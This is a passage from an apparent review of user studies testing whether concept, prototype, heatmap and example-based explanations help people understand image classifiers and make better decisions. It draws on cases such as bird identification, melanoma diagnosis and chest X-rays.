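"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its most important concepts, from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%). A network that can barely detect screen doors is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. Screen doors probably just tend to appear in photographs of bathrooms. A low score can also mean that there were too few labelled examples to train the classifier, so it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network doesn't use the concept.

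### How many concepts can people handle?

The number of concepts also causes problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three received explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked which concepts were present. The screen used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and the participants then guessed which scene the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

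| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts in the photograph that people found | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participant's marks gave the highest score to the network's answer. The researchers chose photographs for which correct marks always led to that answer, so these groups' errors all came from misjudging which concepts were present. Participants given more concepts took longer and missed more of them, and their predictions were no better. Participants given example images did almost as well in less time. Individual results varied widely in every group, so the small differences in the last column are not reliable.

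Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A chart showed how many of the network's answers each version explained correctly, and versions with more concepts explained more. Most people chose a compromise: 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16 and 21% chose 32. Only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on what participants preferred. Participants' performance doesn't justify a limit that high, because they already missed more concepts with 16 than with 8. Many explanations use more than 32, including those of the original concept bottleneck model for birds, and one of the methods Ramaswamy and colleagues studied draws on 1,197. Developers who want to debug a model may accept a longer list than the general public would. Other rich explanations, such as heatmaps arranged in a tree, also take longer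 to read.

### What the users of a bird app wanted

Users of an app can ignore an explanation that participants in an experiment would have to read. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI varied just as much.

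Before seeing any explanations, many participants wanted to know how confident the app was. One suggested that it name only the family, such as wrens, when it wasn't sure of the species. Several wanted details that would help them check an answer, such as which part of a recording contained which bird. They were curious about how the AI worked, but most would not have gone to much trouble to find out.

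The researchers then showed the participants three real identifications from the app, one right and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar training photographs, lists of named concepts, and prototypes. The participants preferred the concepts and prototypes, which resembled the way people explain how to identify a bird. Some complained that they couldn't learn from the heatmaps and similar photographs what to do differently, such as how to take a better picture.

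Fourteen of the 20 participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, while seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app. This makes errors in the explanations more serious, because a beginner would learn a false description and use it to identify birds, whereas a classifier can work around one, as PEEB did.

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up the explanations by hand and told the participants they had done this. The interviews show what people want from an explanation, but not whether they would read a real one correctly.

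### Designing explanations for their readers

These results favour showing a few concepts first, perhaps eight, and the rest on request. A short list can look complete when it isn't, so it should include how much of the score the hidden concepts account for, much like MCD's figure for its leftover part. Concepts that people can't tell apart should be merged, or shown side by side with examples of how they differ.

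Readers need more help with whole scenes than a row of similar images provides. An explanation could show each concept image next to a close match that does not activate the concept. If the same person on the same tracks no longer activates "danger" once the background changes, the reader can see that the background matters without having to infer it from repeated examples. The display could also include a note that all the examples come from one place. Neither railway study tried such aids, so it is unclear whether they would work.

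Whoever prepares the explanation should choose labelled images that resemble the model's training data, and check whether the main concepts still appear with a different set of labelled images. It is also sensible to leave out concepts that the model can barely detect. Leaving out concepts because people find them strange is riskier, since a strange concept may be the fault that the explanation is meant to reveal. It is better to show such a concept without a name.

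An app for the public should also display its confidence and, where possible, suggest a better input, such as a side view of the bird. Before release, its designers could ask test users what each concept shows and then how changing that feature would affect the model's output. With the second question, they could identify people who recognise the snow in every picture but still expect the network to find a wolf on grass.

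## Do people understand a model better with where and what than with a heatmap?

People can recognise a concept, and even name it, without knowing what a model does with it. To show that where-and-what explanations improve understanding, an experiment has to ask people a question about the model that has a known answer, and compare those who saw such an explanation with those who saw a heatmap or something simpler. In experiments of this kind, where-and-what explanations sometimes had a large advantage, but they didn't help with the hardest problem. In one experiment, people learned far more from a plain grid of example images than from concepts.

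### Finding a black border

Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations from Concept Relevance Propagation on members of the public. They trained two versions of an image network, one of which relied on a thick black border around the photograph. Participants saw photographs with this border and an explanation of the network's prediction, then said whether the border had influenced the prediction.

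One group of 25 people saw concept maps with reference examples. Four other groups of 25 saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or SHAP, which divides the output among the parts of the input by a rule from game theory. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maps with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
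| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The concept group was significantly more accurate than every other group. Of the four heatmap methods, Grad-CAM was the best and Integrated Gradients the worst.

People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps blamed the border in 74.9% of the cases where it mattered and 47.4% of the cases where it didn't, a difference of 27.5 percentage points. With concept maps and examples, the difference was 61.7 points, so this richer explanation made people much better at telling the two networks apart, not just more likely to blame the border.

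This is surprising, since a border has a clear location that a heatmap should be able to mark. One possible reason is that a highlight near the edge might refer to the border or to part of the scene beside it, and a row of examples with black borders would show which was meant. But no group saw the examples without the maps, or the maps without the examples, so the experiment can't show which helped. The concept group also saw more pictures.

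Participants rated the concept explanations the least clear of the five and the Integrated Gradients heatmaps among the two clearest. The people who saw those heatmaps were also the most confident in their answers (about 77%), although they did barely better than guessing.

Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. That is normal practice if they calculated the number in advance. But if they added people until the differences became significant, the p-values overstate the evidence, although a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

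### Being told what to look for

The question in this experiment named the border, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much such a warning matters by giving it to only some of the 200 people who rated their dog-breed classifier. About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before. The ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not" recommending it) to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with a control that showed only the network's predictions:

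- heatmaps from SmoothGrad
- scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a category's output is to a concept that someone has defined with example images
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
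| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, people were less keen on the faulty network when they had an explanation, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it.

The advantage of concept scores may be smaller than it looks. Warned participants who saw these scores also rated the sound network lower, at 3 instead of 4. The median difference between the two networks was one point with or without the warning, and also one point for the heatmaps. The warning may have made people harsher in general without making them better at telling the networks apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

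TCAV shows what a model responds to but not where, and only for concepts that someone has defined. To get a score for a hospital tag, a person must first suspect that the tag matters and collect images of it. When Adebayo and colleagues left the spurious feature out of the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't reveal that a network was faulty. Methods that find concepts in the network itself, such as Concept Relevance Propagation and CRAFT, don't need anyone to define the concepts in advance.

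In the researchers' automatic tests, heatmaps also often marked a hospital tag when the network did not use it. For networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Heatmaps of faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but those of sound networks still scored 0.46 to 0.61. False alarms like these could help explain why so many people wrongly blamed the black border. TCAV was less prone to them.

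*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, and suggests that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown spurious features. It compares the explanations of networks that rely on such a feature with those of networks that don't. But a person has to notice the difference for it to help, and someone checking a single network may not have one that avoids the feature to compare it with.

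### Separating content from location

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the forward-simulation benchmark by Colin and colleagues. Participants had to work out for themselves what the network relied on.

One group of participants saw a set of example crops for each of CRAFT's concepts. A second group also saw maps of where each concept appeared in the photograph, and a third saw concepts from the older method ACE. Together with the earlier heatmap results, this gives utility scores for location alone, content alone and both. A score of 1 means no benefit.

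| Explanation | What it shows | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap in each scenario | Location | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | Content | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without maps | Content | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | Both | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

**Husky or wolf.** Averaged over the three rounds, people correctly predicted 61.6% of the network's answers without explanations, 82.5% with Grad-CAM, 84.8% with CRAFT's examples and 94.5% with examples and maps. Knowing only what the network saw helped about as much as knowing only where it looked, and knowing both added about ten percentage points. Having both probably helped because a heatmap could show that the background mattered, and examples could show that the background was snow or grass.

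For images of leaves, people predicted 86.1% of the model's answers with CRAFT's examples and maps, 85.0% with SmoothGrad heatmaps and 75.2% without explanations. CRAFT's gain over heatmaps was too small to mean much. When a heatmap traces the veins or the edge of a leaf, people can probably already see what the feature is, so examples add little.

CRAFT did not help people on the fox task. They correctly predicted 52.2% of the model's answers with CRAFT's examples and maps, and 59.9% without explanations. There were only two possible answers, so 52.2% is close to guessing. CRAFT also scored lower than all six heatmap methods.

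The fox heatmaps looked so similar for both species that people seemed to need to know what the model saw as well as where it looked. CRAFT was designed to show them what it saw, but they still couldn't predict the model's answers.

There are at least two possible reasons. CRAFT's examples may have been too general. People can learn from a group of crops that all show ears that ears matter, but not which shape of ear makes the network answer "kit fox". The network may also have relied on differences that people can't see or describe, in which case even perfect examples might not help. An experiment could test the first explanation by editing only the ears in photographs and showing how the network's answer changes.

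ACE's scores show that adding content is not enough by itself. ACE provides the same kind of information as CRAFT without maps, but it scored lower in all three scenarios, and lower than the best heatmap in each.

Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the concept explanations, and took the scores for heatmaps and for no explanation from the earlier study. This weakens the comparison with heatmaps, because the two sets of people may have differed in ability or motivation. The comparison between CRAFT with and without maps is more reliable, because those groups belonged to the same study. Each group had between 22 and 32 people, so the gap of 0.15 for huskies and wolves is more convincing than the gap of 0.03 for leaves.

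### Comparison with plain examples

Concept explanations contain many example images, and people can learn about a network just by looking at images and its answers. A fair test should therefore include a group that sees the same number of images without any explanation. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*

Peeky and Stretchy are two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, while a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Clear examples of Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type.

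The network could have ignored some of these patterns, so the researchers changed one property at a time and recorded how often its answer changed:

- leg position: 41.7% of images
- animal's colour: 7.1%
- shape of the blocks: 3.9%
- background colour: 2.6%

The figures for block shape and background are close, but changing the shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it either way. The researchers therefore counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but the right answer is less obvious for shape than for legs.

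Each participant saw one of three displays, all containing 50 images. In the plain grid, the images were sorted into five columns by how certain the network was of its answer. The counterfactual display showed animals changing gradually until the network's answer switched. The concept display showed example images for each concept with the matching regions highlighted, so it showed both what the network saw and where. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers, which left 192 participants. Each judged five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

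| Property | Plain grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All properties | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactual images were not significantly better than the plain grid overall (p = 0.44), but they made people much better at noticing the role of colour. In the grid, both colours appeared on both animals, and many people concluded that colour couldn't matter. The counterfactual images showed colour changing together with the network's answer.

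The edits also misled some people by slightly altering the background, which the network did not use consistently. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing the change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

People who saw the concept display did far worse than guessing. About 81% wrongly thought the background mattered, and more than half wrongly thought the legs didn't. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they didn't separate its colour from its shape or posture. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, and were confused when it wasn't.

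These concepts may have been unusually poor. They came from a layer with a coarse 8 by 8 grid, and even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). CRAFT, by contrast, measures each concept's effect on the output. The experiment also had no heatmap group, so it can't show that concepts are worse than heatmaps. It does show that examples with highlighted regions can leave people badly misinformed. It also suggests that outperforming heatmaps is a weak test of a new method, since the method could pass it and still be no better than a sorted grid of images.

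### Prototypes and heatmaps

Prototype explanations also show location and content. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of prototype explanation with two kinds of heatmap. It reports 19 studies with 50 people each, and most of the studies used photographs of birds.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores many small regions separately and adds up the scores. The prototypes came from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype at a time and follows a different branch depending on whether it finds it. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

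In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the correct answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The third row of the table covers only photographs that the network had identified correctly.

| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
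| Accepted right answers | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right answer from four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Average length of study, in minutes | 6.9 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

Prototypes had no consistent advantage. With ProtoPNet, people accepted right answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points for Grad-CAM. But the difference was 18 points with BagNet's heatmaps, and ProtoTree did worse than either heatmap. When choosing from four answers, people did best with Grad-CAM. The studies with prototypes also took considerably longer.

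People may have scored high with Grad-CAM because the heatmap for the right species looked tidier than the other three, rather than because they understood the network. When the network had misidentified the bird, people with Grad-CAM picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

The studies also included a test closer to forward simulation, in which people tried to identify which of the four answers the network had given. When the network was right, they identified its answer 69.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 50.4% with BagNet. BagNet always chooses the category with the most strongly coloured heatmap, so people could in principle have answered every BagNet question by comparing the colours. The studies did not run this test for prototypes.

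Prototypes may have done poorly partly because people and networks judge similarity differently. Participants rated how similar pairs of image parts looked, and their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Participants are less likely to have struggled with the tree itself, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

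*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the design of HIVE was unfair to prototypes. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and such ratings tend to be unreliable. The display also grouped prototypes by category and hid how strongly each had responded, although many of these networks combine evidence differently. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree, for instance, has 511 decision points, and participants made only the last two decisions themselves. A fuller display might represent the network better but would take longer to read.

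Each of the four methods also explains a different network, so a difference between two columns may come from how easy each network is to explain, as well as from the form of the explanation.

Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task. After they learned their scores, the average fell to 3.5. Some said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

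### More information about location

A richer explanation might help simply because it contains more information, whatever the kind. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) tested an explanation that adds a lot of information about where the model looks but none about what it sees there.

The method divides an image into 49 patches and searches for small sets of patches that are each enough for the network to give its original answer with high confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of ImageNet photographs. On average, an image had about two such sets that didn't overlap. A single heatmap can't show that each set is enough on its own. The new explanation displays up to three sets at the top of a branching diagram. Below them, it removes one patch at a time and shows how the network's confidence changes.

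The researchers divided 60 engineering students into three groups. One saw these diagrams, one saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and one saw heatmaps from I-GOS, which searches for the most important pixels. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two copies with different parts covered and predicted which copy the network would recognise with more confidence. Students with diagrams got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM, 5.4 for I-GOS and the 5 expected from guessing.

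The diagrams also made students better at judging their own answers. Students with diagrams were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heatmaps were about equally confident in both cases.

The test suited the diagrams, which show how covering different parts of an image affects the network. The diagrams stayed on the screen during the test, and clicking on one of the two copies highlighted the related parts of the diagram, so students may have looked up some answers instead of working them out. But looking up answers by clicking can't explain the whole advantage. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who had the diagram without the clicking feature scored lower than the original diagram group, but still significantly higher than those with heatmaps.

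A large gain over heatmaps doesn't prove that people needed to know what the network saw, because any extra relevant information may help them. This makes the black-border result harder to interpret, since the concept group saw more pictures as well as a different kind of information. The husky and wolf result is better evidence that knowing what the network saw helps, because examples without any maps were about as useful as the best heatmap.

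Students took longer to read the diagrams than the heatmaps. Extra time could improve people's answers by making them think harder, and experimenters rarely control for it. But it can't explain all of the gains from richer explanations, because people spent about twice as long on the ProtoPNet studies as on those with Grad-CAM and were still worse at choosing the right answer from four.

### How strong is the overall record?

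The evidence is more mixed than Müller's summary suggests. Müller reports that combinations of where and what always beat ordinary heatmaps, based on six studies, including those by Achtibat et al., Fel et al. and Adebayo et al.

Adebayo and colleagues tested concept scores and heatmaps separately, so no participant used both. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, also on the list, developed TCAV, but participants in their experiment with captioned photographs saw only heatmaps. The CRAFT study did test a combination. It counts as a success, so a count of studies hides that CRAFT did worse than every heatmap with the foxes.

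The fox results also challenge the idea that heatmaps fail mainly when people need to know what a network sees. If that were true, adding this information should have helped most with the foxes, but it helped most with huskies and wolves, where heatmaps already worked well. The idea may still be right if CRAFT failed to supply the detail people needed. To test this, researchers would need a network whose rule they know exactly and a correct explanation of that rule.

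Heatmaps might also do better in neutral comparisons than in the showcase studies that Müller warns about. Achtibat and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both tested their own methods. Sixt and colleagues took more precautions. They adapted existing approaches, registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and included a simple alternative that could plausibly have performed best. Their results were much less favourable to concepts.

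Unpublished failures could distort the record further. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), in which a team at Oregon State University reviews its own work, says that AI's publishing culture discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail. One of the team's own methods reduces a network to a few concepts and shows a heatmap for each. These explanations helped non-experts tell five similar kinds of seagull apart, raising their accuracy from 56% to 72%. The team also reports a failure: with four categories of breast cancer cells, the explanations made no difference, because people quickly learned to do the task almost as well as the network without them.

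Both tasks measured how well people classified the images, which is different from how well they understood the network. The team points out that the two are easy to confuse, because if a network is usually right, a person who knows the subject can predict most of its answers without learning how it works. In several of the team's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse. The team suggests asking people to predict the behavior of several networks that differ in accuracy. Someone who only named the bird in each photograph would then predict the weaker networks' answers badly.

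## Do people make better decisions with richer explanations?

A dermatologist who uses an AI to check a mole needs the right diagnosis as well as a good idea of how the AI works. An experiment on decisions has to measure how much the explanation improves them beyond the AI's answer alone. When doctors classified medical images, plain heatmaps usually gave no further improvement. Richer explanations did in a few experiments, though usually by only a few percentage points.

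### Training an AI to name and mark what it finds

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The AI names the features it finds, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlines them on the image.

The training set came from 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and moles. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the diagnoses, chose the relevant features from a fixed list and marked where they appeared. The network learned to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Like other concept bottleneck models, it bases its answer only on the named features.

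Training also pushed the network to look where the dermatologists had looked. For each feature, it compared a Grad-CAM heatmap with the region they had marked:

overlap = 2 × shared area / (heatmap area + marked area)

If the heatmap covers 100 cells, the dermatologists marked 60, and the two share 40, the overlap is 80 / 160 = 0.5. Training minimised the total

L = L(features) + 10 × L(location)

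where L(features) penalises wrong features and L(location) is one minus the average overlap.

The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas identified correctly and the share of moles identified correctly, so an AI that called everything a mole would score 50%.

The explanations also reflected a quirk in the training labels. One dermatologist had chosen "melanoma simulator" for most of the moles, so the AI often gave this as its reason, and many of the doctors who later tested the AI disagreed with that reason.

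### Two tests with dermatologists

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, completed three phases at least two weeks apart. Each person diagnosed the same 15 images in every phase. They worked without AI in the first phase, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third.

Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw the explanation. The gain from the diagnosis was clearly significant, but the extra 0.9 points from the explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Compared with seeing the diagnosis alone, seeing the explanation too raised their confidence in their own answers by an average of 12.3% and their trust in the AI by 17.5%. Their trust was about 7 out of 10 whether the AI reported strong or weak evidence.

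*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later found a larger gain, testing a revised system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone, then diagnosed them again at least two weeks later with the explanation added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The dermatologists always had the AI's diagnosis, so the study can't show how much the AI itself helped. It also didn't measure confidence or trust.

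The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for the better result. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas those in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust. The AI was also more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence feature. That last reason fits the finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that people overlook more concepts when the list is longer. But all these things changed at once, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

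The revised network predicts the diagnosis and the features side by side so that it can learn from images without marked features. The diagnosis is no longer based on the features, so a doctor may take a feature as the AI's reason when the AI didn't rely on it. Doctors can still benefit, because a correctly named and outlined feature may alert them to something they had missed. A gain in doctors' accuracy is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

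In both studies, doctors saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, but that research used radiology images, not skin photographs. Showing half of the participants the explanations first would have dealt with the problem. Neither study included a group that saw only the words or only the outlines, so we also don't know which part helped.

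The eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined an image more closely when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes paused on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. The explanations gave them more to look at, but we can't tell from the pauses what they were thinking.

### Adding heatmaps to named concepts

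Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, came closer to testing location separately. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw the concepts the AI had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale", and could change each concept's value with a slider. Half also saw a heatmap for each concept.

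The experts were right 75% of the time (45 of 60 answers) with concepts alone and 81.7% of the time (49 of 60) with heatmaps as well. Each group had six people, and a one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.09. No group worked without the AI or saw only its answer, so the gain from the concepts themselves is unknown.

The same researchers also tested 104 people, mostly university staff and students, on the card game blackjack. The AI suggested moves and, for some groups, showed concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. There were eight groups of 13, combining a more or a less accurate AI with four displays:

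- no explanation
- concepts
- concepts that the player could edit
- editable concepts with heatmaps

Furby and colleagues found that people who saw concepts chose the AI's move more often than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.036). Players who edited concepts also agreed with the AI more, but greater agreement didn't lead to significantly better moves.

One comparison is more favourable to concepts. With the more accurate AI, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time with plain concepts and 84.6% without explanations. With the less accurate AI, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both AIs, the difference was just significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence because it was one of many comparisons in a small experiment.

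### Letting people correct the concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments with all the comparison groups that Furby and colleagues lacked. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar kind of problem with fuzzy concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people identified photographs of two similar species of sparrow, an unfamiliar problem with concepts that were easier to check, such as "striped chest".

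Each person judged ten items, and the AI was correct on eight of them. The display showed six concepts as boxes, blue if the AI had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The boxes did not show where the AI had detected each concept. In the interactive version, people could click a box to change it and see whether the AI's answer changed.

| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
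|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of AI support were significantly better than none, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two displays with concepts were significantly better than no support. But neither display was significantly better than the AI's answer alone, so this doesn't show that the concepts made the difference. The concepts added between two and four points in both experiments, while the answer alone added five or six.

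In the sparrow experiment, people mostly edited the concepts that the AI had got wrong. They changed 33% of those and only 5% of the ones it had got right. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, so editing didn't help there.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow experiment, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly better than with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful, and the researchers didn't exclude less careful people from the other groups. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This makes self-selection less likely to explain the whole improvement, but the comparison is still unfair.

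Another problem with the sparrow experiment is that the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group with no AI. They assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers. The results stayed the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random.

#### When the AI names the wrong concepts

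A wrongly detected concept can make people reject a correct answer. If the AI correctly identifies a sparrow but reports no striped chest on a bird that plainly has one, a user may reasonably doubt the identification too.

Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in the sparrow experiment. They checked the concepts in every photograph by hand and examined only cases where the AI's answer was right. When people couldn't edit the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 0.72. At that rate, one wrong concept would lower a 90% chance of being right to about 87%. Wrong concepts had almost no effect when people could edit them.

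The difference between the two displays was significant (p = 0.042), but the fall in the display without editing was not significant on its own. No photograph had more than two wrong concepts, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The result is a plausible reason to be cautious about showing concepts that the AI detects badly, but it needs a proper test.

### Following wrong advice

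Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is rejecting advice that is right. An explanation should ideally help people tell good advice from bad, but it may just make them agree with the AI more often.

Suppose a doctor judges 100 images and the AI is right about 80. Without explanations, the doctor follows 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The doctor is then correct on 68 of the images the AI got right and 8 of the images it got wrong, for a total of 76. With explanations, the doctor follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, and is correct on 72 and 4 images, again a total of 76. The doctor now agrees with the AI on 88 images instead of 80, but is no more accurate.

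The 2024 melanoma study shows signs of this pattern. When doctors saw explanations, their overall agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, a small but statistically significant increase. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase wasn't significant, but the results show no sign that the explanations helped doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

The email experiment had a better result. When the AI was wrong, people judged 68% of the emails correctly with concepts they couldn't edit, compared with 55% with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.047). With sparrows, no kind of support made a significant difference when the AI was wrong. Naming what the AI has found doesn't always protect people from its mistakes, as the ingredient lists in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed. The benefit probably depends on whether people use the information to check the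 answer.

#### Words with and without a location

A written explanation can improve diagnosis even if it doesn't mark anything on the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

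Some of that 7.2-point gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it just gave a diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20 that could account for up to five points. Longer explanations were also not always better. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons were only 2.5 points more accurate than without AI.

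*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) had 85 healthcare practitioners analyse chest X-rays with an AI that explained its advice through text, heatmaps or both. Text alone led to significant overreliance on the AI, and adding heatmaps reduced it. This is the most direct evidence that showing both what a model sees and where it looks can protect people from wrong advice. One possible reason is that a doctor can check a marked region against the X-ray, whereas a fluent sentence may sound right without showing where to look. The usefulness of each kind of explanation also depended on how much correct information it contained and whether its quality matched the correctness of the AI's advice.

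#### A marked region or a similar case

Showing people where a model looked doesn't always make them more critical of its advice. In another experiment with chest X-rays, 220 physicians received advice from a simulated AI. One group saw a box around the region behind the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosed disease and was told that it resembled the patient's. Each physician judged eight cases, and the AI was wrong about two.

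| AI's advice | Correct diagnoses with a marked region | Correct diagnoses with a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, physicians did significantly better with a box marking a region. They also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds instead of 23. Radiologists benefited from the box mainly when the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians mainly when it reported high confidence.

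When the AI was wrong, both groups did badly, with no significant difference between them. However, physicians who saw marked regions agreed with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. They may have accepted the advice without checking it thoroughly, which saves time when the AI is right but is dangerous when it isn't. The physicians didn't rate either explanation as significantly more useful.

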